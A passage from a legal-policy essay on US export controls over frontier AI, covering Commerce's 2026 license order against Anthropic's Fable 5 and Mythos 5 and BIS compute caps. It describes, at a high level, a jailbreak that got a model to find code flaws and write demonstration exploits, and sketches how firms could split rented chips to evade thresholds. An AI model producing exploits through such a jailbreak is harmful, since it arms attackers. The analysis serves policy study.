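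The two sides then negotiated almost daily. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but gave no exemption for Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users one by one, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

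On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* claims that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He did not say how the department would decide that, or how the company could appeal.

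### What set it off

Officials gave several explanations. On the day of the letter, an unnamed official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That is a reason to delay a dangerous model for everyone, and it has little to do with whether a user is foreign.

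According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that weekend that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He also wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lutnick's letter instead cited a risk involving foreign military intelligence. In July Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of what would happen if the model spread, S&P Global reported. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the matter.

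According to Anthropic, the government gave it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company watched a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Its statement that evening did not mention a request to withdraw the model.

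The two accounts differ most on what Amazon's researchers got the model to do. Anthropic calls the work routine and defensive. Spencer Fane writes that the researchers also produced demonstration exploit code, which shows how to attack a flaw. This matters because a list of flaws helps the software's owner as much as an attacker, while a working exploit mostly helps the attacker. Spencer Fane adds that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced the results in Anthropic's own tests. Those tests are the main public evidence that the capability was common.

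More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters article *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Their judgment carries weight on whether defenders needed the models, but less on the jailbreak, because Luta Security, a security firm that supported the letter, acknowledged that colleagues across the industry had not yet read Amazon's paper.

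It is also uncertain whether the government had cleared Fable 5 before its launch. Axios reported that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. Freifeld and Shepardson reported that the government had approved the release, which is a much stronger claim. Each report relies on one unnamed person close to Anthropic, possibly the same person.

### The letter's two legal grounds

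Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the section's interagency process before treating the two models as emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters need no interagency review, which does not answer the members' question.

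The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user".

But section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign person worldwide. A Canadian accountant needed a license, and so did a British engineer on Anthropic's staff. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the public record gives some basis for the government's fear, since the models reportedly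 had offensive hacking abilities, but still calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

The best defense of the order's breadth is that the provision covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence service could open an account through a front company in any country. BIS used similar reasoning in November 2026 when it required licenses for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, but it chose those countries because it saw an unusual risk there. The June order makes sense only if the risk is unacceptable for every foreigner in every country, including allies. And if a front company can hide behind a Canadian customer, it can also hide behind an American one, and section 744.22 gives BIS no way to cover American customers.

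Both grounds also assume that Anthropic was exporting or releasing something, which could have been the model's weights, the running model that people use over the internet, or the individual answers it gives them.

### The weights

Export law fits a model's weights best because they are a file, and sending a file abroad is an export whether the law classifies it as software or as technology. That includes sending a copy to the developer's own servers in another country. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "actual technology item".

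Even here, the definitions of technology leave some doubt. ECRA defines it as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of some other item, and the EAR use the word "required". Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified the item that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. Commerce could answer that the weights are necessary for using the model, because nobody can run it without them. The EAR list "models" among their examples of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, when it cannot have meant AI models.

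Whether the law treats model weights as technology or as object code matters most for foreign employees inside the United States. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code. BIS put weights in the technology part of the control list in its 2025 entry, which has since been deleted. Under that classification, letting a French engineer copy the weights in San Francisco is an export to France. A company could argue that weights resemble object code, since a machine runs them and no person can read them. If a court agreed, the engineer could work with the weights in San Francisco without a license, but the company would still need a license to send them to Paris if BIS required one.

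As Rozenshtein noted, a control on the weights would not have applied to Anthropic's customers and would have mainly affected its foreign staff. Such a control would be useful against a developer that planned to sell or hand over a copy of a dangerous model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could impose it in a more orderly way by publishing technical criteria in the 0Y521 series, its temporary classification for new items, so that every developer would know which models counted.

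### The running model

Lutnick's order went further and covered use of the models over the internet. For a user abroad, the government has to show that Anthropic sent something controlled out of the country. For a foreign user in the United States, it has to show a "release" of technology or source code.

A release requires that the foreign person learn something about the controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. The essay describes calling this a release as "a considerable stretch", and if it was not one, Commerce had no authority over foreigners using the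 models inside the United States.

BIS's published advice also favors the company. Three of its advisory opinions deal with cloud computing. Mayer Brown says that industry has relied on them widely and that they remain on BIS's website.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the first two of three BIS opinions. In 2009, BIS considered a customer who uses a cloud provider's computers to create controlled technology and then downloads it abroad. It concluded that the provider "would not be the 'exporter'". In 2011, it applied the same reasoning to the provider's staff. Since the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, it needs no deemed export license for foreign technicians who can access that data. In 2014, BIS considered customers who use software over a network and found no export. Mayer Brown reads the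 three opinions to mean that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

The 2009 and 2011 opinions help Anthropic less than that summary suggests, because they concern a provider that rents out computers to customers who supply the program and the data. An AI company supplies the program that writes the answer. If an answer contains controlled technology, it is harder for the company to say that only the customer exported it. The 2014 opinion fits better, because Anthropic's customers use a program without receiving a copy.

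BIS can change its interpretation, and because of ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, a challenger probably could not win just by showing that BIS had failed to explain the change. But BIS's earlier advice still matters in deciding what "export" ordinarily means, and members of Congress who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act evidently read the term as BIS had.

BIS avoided this question in its November remote-access rule. The rule regulates the chips in a data center and what the operator does with them, as the National Law Review explains, so BIS did not need to claim that a Chinese engineer who logs in from Shanghai receives an export. The same approach does not cover foreigners' use of a model on American servers, because no chips go abroad.

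Commerce's best argument for controlling access may be that it allows *distillation*, in which someone trains their own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. The argument is that giving a rival enough access to rebuild much of the technology amounts to releasing it.

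The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code. A skilled programmer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed export rule. So the possibility of laborious extraction should not turn access to a model into a release. This argument works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because shipping object code overseas is an export in any case. For users abroad, the government's difficulty is simpler, since the model's answer crosses the border while the model stays where it is.

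Distillation also requires a great many answers. It might justify limiting customers who send millions of systematic queries, or requiring developers to detect them, but it gives no reason to cut off somebody who asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.

### The answers

Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer could be controlled technology. If a foreign user asks for help with an attack tool controlled under the EAR, and the model replies with information needed to develop or use it, the company has clearly released that information to the user. This argument avoids the problem with release and doesn't require the model itself to be an export.

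The argument that the law controls only certain answers is also the only one that makes the jailbreak legally important. If the weights are the controlled item, or if using the model is an export, the controls apply however well the safeguards work. But if only certain answers are controlled, safeguards that reliably block them leave nothing to license. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would have to be preventive, based on the claim that the safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

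Lutnick instead required a license for the models by name, and did not say which answers worried him or which controlled items they would help someone develop. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers the model has not yet given are at most potential access, which BIS has said is not release.

An order on outputs would also have to exclude anything already public. If a model repeats a description of a software flaw from a published security bulletin, the EAR do not control that information, however useful it is to an attacker. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were already known. They may not have been published, but if they were, the model's answers about them could not support a license requirement.

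A rule on outputs would be the narrowest of the three controls for safety purposes, and perhaps the easiest to defend. BIS could tell a developer that it needs a license to give foreign users working exploits or instructions for making a pathogen, and let the developer decide how to prevent those outputs. The rule would do nothing about a model that escapes its operators' control, because that danger comes from what the model does, not from what its users learn.

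### Published models and the First Amendment

The Harvard Law Review essay calls the EAR's exclusion for published material, in section 734.7, a "plausible out" for Anthropic because so many people could use Fable 5. That reading seems generous, since Anthropic let the public use the model but gave nobody a copy of it.

The exclusion matters much more for open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, so BIS could not use a letter to restrict weights that were already public. It could not require the developer to take the file down, and removing the file would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. An American developer that expected a letter like Lutnick's could therefore avoid it by publishing the model first, even if the model was dangerous and its release could not be undone.

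To prevent this, BIS would have to require a license before publication, and the encryption cases of the 1990s would be a legal obstacle. In those cases, mathematicians and programmers wanted to publish encryption software that the government treated first as a weapon and later as a dual-use item. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over his program Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the EAR's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The judges gave no opinion on object code.

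That decision carries less weight than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. Later that year, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules were valid. In 1996, a federal judge in Washington had rejected a challenge by the engineer Philip Karn after the State Department restricted a diskette containing source code printed in a cryptography book, even though it let the book itself leave the country freely.

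The decisions for Bernstein and Junger protect code because people read it. Nobody reads weights that way, so Bullock and colleagues thought the government might have a better case for restricting them. A developer could answer that researchers still study weights and learn from them. Judges might also be more willing to accept a narrow rule, aimed at models that tests had shown could help build biological weapons, than one that covered every model above a certain size.

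The position is almost the reverse for a running model's answers. They are usually in plain language, and requiring a license to show them to foreigners looks a lot like requiring permission to speak. But it is unsettled whether a model's answers count as speech and, if they do, whether the speaker is the developer or the person who asked. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the answers "arguably" informational materials, which Congress has exempted from sanctions. It describes the EAR as lacking this limit, but section 4813 of ECRA extends it to export control law.

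Anthropic might also have argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The evidence comes from its other dispute, over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the record behind that decision as "slim". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported that the judge found the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September, however, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither court was ruling on the export order. Still, ECRA's exemption from ordinary review would not block a retaliation claim against an order like Lutnick's, because the claim would be constitutional.

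### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an American firm that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, did ask a court to decide whether Commerce could do this. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to vacate the order (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225), and it planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also disputed that using a model over the cloud is a release, and it raised the argument about informational materials.

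Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026). No judge ruled on any of these questions.

The next order could easily end the same way. A letter takes effect in hours while a lawsuit takes months, and the government can withdraw the letter once it has what it wants. The company that receives the letter also has reason to bargain instead of suing, since the officials it would sue are the ones who can let its product back on the market. Customers such as Legion risk less by suing, but they have no reason to continue once the model returns.

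### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. They lost both models because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Checking each account holder would not have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig explains, customers build models into their own tools, and those tools and automated agents send requests without anyone logging in. If an American bank's software calls Fable 5 and a foreign analyst uses the software, the analyst has used Fable 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes and faced a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so it cut off all users, the only response certain to comply with the rule.

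The shutdown went further than the law required, which suited anyone who wanted the model stopped for safety reasons. A developer that had verified its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans that evening. Since June, developers have had a reason to collect that information, and Greenberg Traurig advises developers' customers to work out which of their own users are foreign nationals. The better developers and their customers get at this, the less a similar letter will do to stop a model that would be dangerous in an American's hands.

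The letter also left Anthropic's American staff free to run both models inside the company, improve them and train successors. An accident that began there would not have violated the letter. Export law can stop a model from reaching foreigners, and in June that happened to stop its release, but it did not stop the work inside the company.

The government made its gains through bargaining. Besides the three promises in Lutnick's letter, Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic agreed to let the government evaluate its frontier models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for joint research. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Safety researchers have wanted several of these measures for years. The government got them from one company, on terms the government has not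 fully disclosed, by using a power that Legion's judge never had the chance to examine.

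## Whether export licenses can cap computing power

Export law works better for chips than for chatbots because chips have to be shipped. But a license requirement only makes the seller ask before exporting chips, without limiting how many go abroad. BIS creates a cap when it publishes a number and refuses applications that would exceed it. The closest it has come is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Biden administration issued in its last week and the Trump administration never enforced, so nobody knows how well its limits would have worked. In 2026 BIS wrote two more rules that put numbers on computing power, one for H200-class chips sold to China and one for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies.

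### Tiers and allocations

The Diffusion Rule required a license to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, describes three tiers of countries that determined how easily a buyer could get a license. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in tier 1 countries could generally buy chips for use there without a license if they certified that they would not pass them on to restricted users. Tier 3 was Macau and Country Group D:5, where BIS kept its presumption of denial. Tier 2 was every other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Brazil.

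The country caps applied only to tier 2. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave each country in that tier an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. Reviewers would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its allocation, and then refuse them. The allocation was cumulative, so a country that used it up in 2026 would have had nothing left for 2027. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its country's limit to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

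Data center operators that met BIS's security standards, which the rule called validated end users, could get far more. The rule divided them into two kinds. A *national* operator could be based anywhere outside tier 3 and received a separate allowance in each country where BIS approved it. The allowance started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose each quarter to 5.064 billion in 2027. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts the final figure at 320,000 chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these allowances did not count against the country's own allocation. A tier 2 country with three such operators could therefore have received nearly a million H100s on top of its 50,000.

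*Universal* operators had to be based in tier 1. They had no fixed limit, but BIS limited the share of their computing power they could place outside tier 1 to 25 percent in total and 7 percent in any one country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Under the 7 percent rule, a company with a million H100s could install up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and if it doubled its fleet by building in Texas, it could install up to 140,000.

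Small buyers could purchase up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license under an exception for low volumes. The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. BIS planned to track each country's allocation by adding up the chips it had licensed, so purchases under the exception would apparently not have counted toward the allocation.

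These numbers would have limited computing power in most individual countries but done little to limit the world total. Tier 2 had more than 100 countries, so the basic allocations alone added up to over five million H100s, not counting chips for approved operators. This fit BIS's goals, which were to influence where companies built the largest clusters and to keep most of them under friendly control. Capping the total for safety reasons would require much smaller allocations and a limit on tier 1 as well.

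### Closed models above 10²⁶ operations

The Diffusion Rule also created ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS chose training computation as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was about twice what the most advanced models of the time had used, so no existing model was affected.

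Sending such weights to another country would have required a license. Companies based in tier 1 could have used an exception if they stored the weights in a secure facility. Reviewers would have presumed denial of applications from everyone else. Regular, permanent employees of companies based in tier 1 would not have needed a license to see the weights, whatever their nationality. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic contained no such exemption.

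A version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American chips. If a laboratory in Abu Dhabi had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on imported H100s, it would have needed permission from BIS to send the weights to a partner in Egypt, even if no American had worked on the model. This is the closest BIS has come to tying export law to the size of a training run.

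But the control applied to moving the weights, not to training the model. BIS limited training separately, through conditions on access to chips. Tier 1 companies that used their exemption from chip licenses had to certify that they would not rent the chips to companies based outside tier 1 for training models above the threshold. Approved data center operators accepted the same restriction and also could not train such a model themselves outside tier 1. They could fine-tune an existing model if the extra training was no more than 25 percent of the original.

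The exemptions would also have weakened the control over time. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a better open-weight model. A company could also have trained an open-weight model further in private without coming under the control, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. These exemptions make sense for protecting an American lead, since guarding a closed model that is worse than a free one achieves little, but much less sense for safety, because the control would have relaxed as dangerous abilities became more widely available.

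### H200-class chips for China

The rule that moved H200s to case-by-case review in January 2026 also sets a limit on volume, though not a fixed one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The easier review applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that would reach China from a third country and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

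The exporter must certify that the Chinese orders will not make American customers wait longer for any of its advanced chips, and that the foundries making the chips will not divert capacity that would otherwise serve American users. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before they are exported.

The volume limit applies separately to each type of chip. The total computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total that customers in the United States received between the product's launch and the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered two million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to one million to China and Macau. Further deliveries to American customers would raise that limit.

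If the nearly 880,000 chips that Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 were all H200s, which have about the same TPP as H100s, China had permission to buy more than 17 times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule allotted to India or Brazil. BIS said the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States. A cap tied to American purchases serves that purpose well, but it cannot hold the world's computing power below a given level, because it rises whenever Americans buy more.

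### Rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent access to chips that they could not buy. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centers there began renting computing power to Chinese customers. BIS responded with the November 2026 rule, which contains the threshold of 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) used in the Malaysian example.

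BIS says it will review applications case by case, so crossing the 12 million threshold triggers a review rather than an automatic refusal. Data centers already over the threshold when the rule came out must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that there is no exception for data centers that American companies run abroad.

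WilmerHale calls the threshold of 12 million TPP notably low, at less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import without a license. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the Diffusion Rule's applied to purchases by companies from friendly or neutral countries, while the new one applies to services for Chinese companies. But the new threshold is certainly low compared with what frontier developers use.

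The threshold counts capacity at one data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by putting 400 chips in each of two buildings and running them as one cluster. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers indirect access, such as when a data center rents to a Singaporean company that is training models for a Chinese one, if the exporter has reason to know this.

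The exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. The definition, quoted by WilmerHale, covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and excludes systems that generate new content. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. BIS made the exception because, in its view, recommenders do not pose the same threat to national security. However, the same chips can run a recommender during the day and train a language model at night. The definition prohibits this, but BIS would have to know what was running on the machines to enforce it.

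### How long a training run would take

The three rules look very different once their limits are converted into time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice, chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 35 percent of that speed. Then:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.35)

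At about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 750 H100s would take about 380 million seconds, or 12 years, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would take 66 days.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: service to companies from D:5 countries or Macau | 12 million | about 750 | 12 years |
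| Diffusion Rule: one buyer, one year, no license | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | 5.3 years |
| Diffusion Rule: one tier 2 country | 790 million | about 50,000 | 66 days |
| Diffusion Rule: tier 2 country with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 | 33 days |
| Diffusion Rule: one national operator in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | about 320,000 | 10 days |
| January 2026 rule: one type of chip sold to China | half of US deliveries | no fixed number | depends on US deliveries |

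The 35 percent figure is an assumption, but the conclusions do not depend much on it. Even if the chips always ran at their theoretical peak, 750 of them would need more than four years and 50,000 would need 23 days.

A country that put its whole basic allocation into one cluster could have trained a model above the rule's own threshold in about two months. A training run 100 times larger would have taken 18 years, so the allocation would have prevented it. The November threshold, by contrast, would keep a Chinese customer of any single data center well below 10²⁶ operations, because 750 H100s running at 35 percent of peak performance perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year.

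These limits only restrict speed, though, so a developer with fewer chips can perform the same number of operations by training for longer. The calculations also assume that the developer gains nothing from better training methods, which would produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A rule aimed at dangerous training runs would have to limit the operations in each run. To enforce it, the government would need to know how the chips had been used, but export licenses are much better at recording where chips are.

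### Splitting the chips up

A company that faces a limit can try to divide its chips among more buyers, customers or sites than the limit covers. How well this works depends on what the rule counts.

The Diffusion Rule capped licensed purchases by country, so all buyers in India shared one allocation. The low-volume exception instead set a limit for each parent company. One buyer could have imported 1,700 H100s a year for three years, then used all 5,100 to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 21 months. Twenty unrelated buyers could have imported 34,000 in a single year, enough to finish the same run in 97 days if they pooled them. They would have had to pool the chips without transferring them to one owner, because the exception did not cover transfers within a country.

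The November rule counts computing power by data center, and summaries of it differ on whether it adds different customers together. Holland & Knight refers to computing power provided to "companies" based in the restricted countries, while the National Law Review refers to access for "a company". BIS uses both forms in its own introduction to the rule. Suppose an operator in Thailand rents 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms. If the rule adds customers together, the total is about 111 million TPP, more than nine times the threshold, and the operator needs a license. If it counts each firm separately, each uses about 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold, and the operator doesn't need a license. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle this in a revised rule.

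Splitting a run across sites is harder to stop. A Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s from each of 48 unrelated operators, for a total of 33,600, without taking any operator over the threshold. Working as a single cluster, those chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 98 days. If the operators linked their data centers, the rule would count the total. But the customer might link the data centers itself, over the internet, without telling anybody. The license requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows, and an operator that had checked its own customer properly would know of only 700 chips.

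Slow connections between distant sites make it hard to train one large model this way, so the real run would take longer than 98 days. The firm could avoid that problem by using each site to train a smaller model or to run a finished one for its users. For running finished models, 48 separate sites are nearly as good as one, and BIS says it wants to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training.

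The low threshold does make evasion laborious. To keep the 670,000 H100s that China reportedly rents below 12 million TPP per operator, Chinese firms would have to spread them over nearly 900 unlinked data centers. With a higher threshold, such as the Diffusion Rule's 50,000 chips, they would need only 14. For any compute cap, a lower threshold is harder to evade but requires the government to check many more ordinary businesses.

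### Whether the Act covers rented computing power

BIS's legal authority for the November rule is open to doubt. Section 4812 of ECRA covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS had previously advised that rented computing power falls outside all three. WilmerHale adds that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, but then issued the rule without one. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

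How well the rule would stand up in court probably depends on which of its requirements somebody challenges.

The duty on companies that ship chips has the strongest legal basis. Sending a server to Thailand is an export, and BIS has long required licenses for exports that the seller knows will serve a prohibited use. Here the prohibited use is renting computing power to certain customers. BIS is still regulating the shipment, and the rental only determines whether it needs a license.

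The next requirement applies to a data center that already has its chips and later takes on Chinese customers. BIS treats this as a change of end use, which falls within its definition of an in-country transfer. That is a fair reading of the definition, although it subjects a foreign company's decision to accept a new customer to American export law. A Malaysian operator could argue that the chips' use has not changed, since it was already renting them out.

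BIS has the most trouble justifying a license requirement for data centers that were serving Chinese customers before the rule and want to continue, because nothing has been shipped and neither the use nor the user has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition in the EAR the required license would lift. This may be why BIS threatens these operators with future restrictions on exports and does not mention fines. It has ample power to refuse them new chips, but that is a weak threat against operators that don't plan to expand.

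BIS's support for the failed bill would be awkward for it in court but probably would not lose it the case. The D.C. Circuit gave little weight to a pending bill in *Changji Esquel*, and a challenger would have to show that ECRA clearly prohibits end-use controls on chips, which it does not. Still, if BIS claims it always had a power that it asked Congress for, a judge may be more inclined to read the statute narrowly.

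If the rule survives, BIS could use the same structure for more than keeping Chinese companies out. It could require a license for exports to any foreign data center that gave any customer more than a stated amount of computing power. That would cap large training runs abroad, whoever ran them, provided BIS could justify it under the Act's purposes. The present rule does not go that far. It lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a license, but according to the National Law Review only where there is an unacceptable risk of the restricted end use. BIS could not use such a notice to stop a Brazilian laboratory from training a model that the laboratory could not control.

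### The chips that stay in the United States

The largest gap in any cap based on export law is inside the United States. Under sections 734.13 to 734.16 of the EAR, the regulations cover only events that involve a foreign country or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. A company in Texas can therefore buy 500,000 chips and train a model on them without a license, so BIS can't limit its computing power by refusing one.

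The gap even affects controls on foreign companies. WilmerHale describes the November rule as covering hardware on its way to "any foreign country". A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the data center rule, because nobody would be exporting the chips. American cloud providers would still have to watch for customers training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as BIS warned them in 2025.

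BIS seems to have had this problem in mind when it wrote the Diffusion Rule. The rule barred approved operators from training the largest models in tier 2 countries, but let them sell access to finished models and rent out chips for running them. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, BIS would forbid these services only if the United States also restricted them at home. Barring an operator in Poland from selling a service would have achieved little if its customers could buy the same service from Virginia.

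The ratios in these rules also encourage companies to add computing power in the United States. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American cloud company that added chips at home could install more abroad. Under the H200 rule, a chipmaker that sells more at home may sell more to China. Neither limit would slow the growth of the world's total computing power.

Export licenses don't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power appears to be. The research group Epoch AI estimated in April 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers and that China had about 15 percent. The database covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and companies have built many more since, so the current share could be quite different. But if the US share of the world total is near 75 percent, even a perfect licensing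 system would leave out about three quarters of the computing power that a global cap is meant to limit. It would also miss chips that China makes for itself.

BIS could regulate some domestic computing power indirectly. The Diffusion Rule measured each universal operator's chips across its whole corporate group, including those in the United States, and required reports on them twice a year. An American company had to accept those terms only if it wanted the easier route for building abroad. BIS could make a limit on domestic training a condition of that route, but a company could avoid the limit by building only in the United States, and a court might question the limit's connection to exports.

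A true cap would need a domestic statute that directly regulates the ownership or use of computing power. Congress has done something similar for chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each country no more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for purposes such as medical research. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the treaty inside the United States. Under it, BIS collects declarations from American chemical plants and accompanies international inspectors who visit them. BIS already ran export controls, but it needed this second statute for its domestic role.

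A law on computing power could start by requiring the owners of large data centers to register their chips, using TPP to decide which chips must be registered. It would then need to require a license for any training run above a set number of operations, whether the developer owned or rented the chips, and require cloud providers to report customers who approached that number. The agency in charge would need the power to inspect data centers and stop a run in progress. The law would also need a rule for adding up runs across companies and sites, or developers could split their work as Chinese firms can under the November rule.

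Such a law would conflict with ECRA's policy of maintaining American leadership, so Congress would have to say which prevails. It would also change what American officials could ask of other governments. Malaysia, for example, might agree to limit its data centers if the arrangement also limited those in Texas. The Diffusion Rule would have limited Malaysia to 50,000 chips while setting no limit for companies in Texas.

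## How far US rules bind companies in other countries

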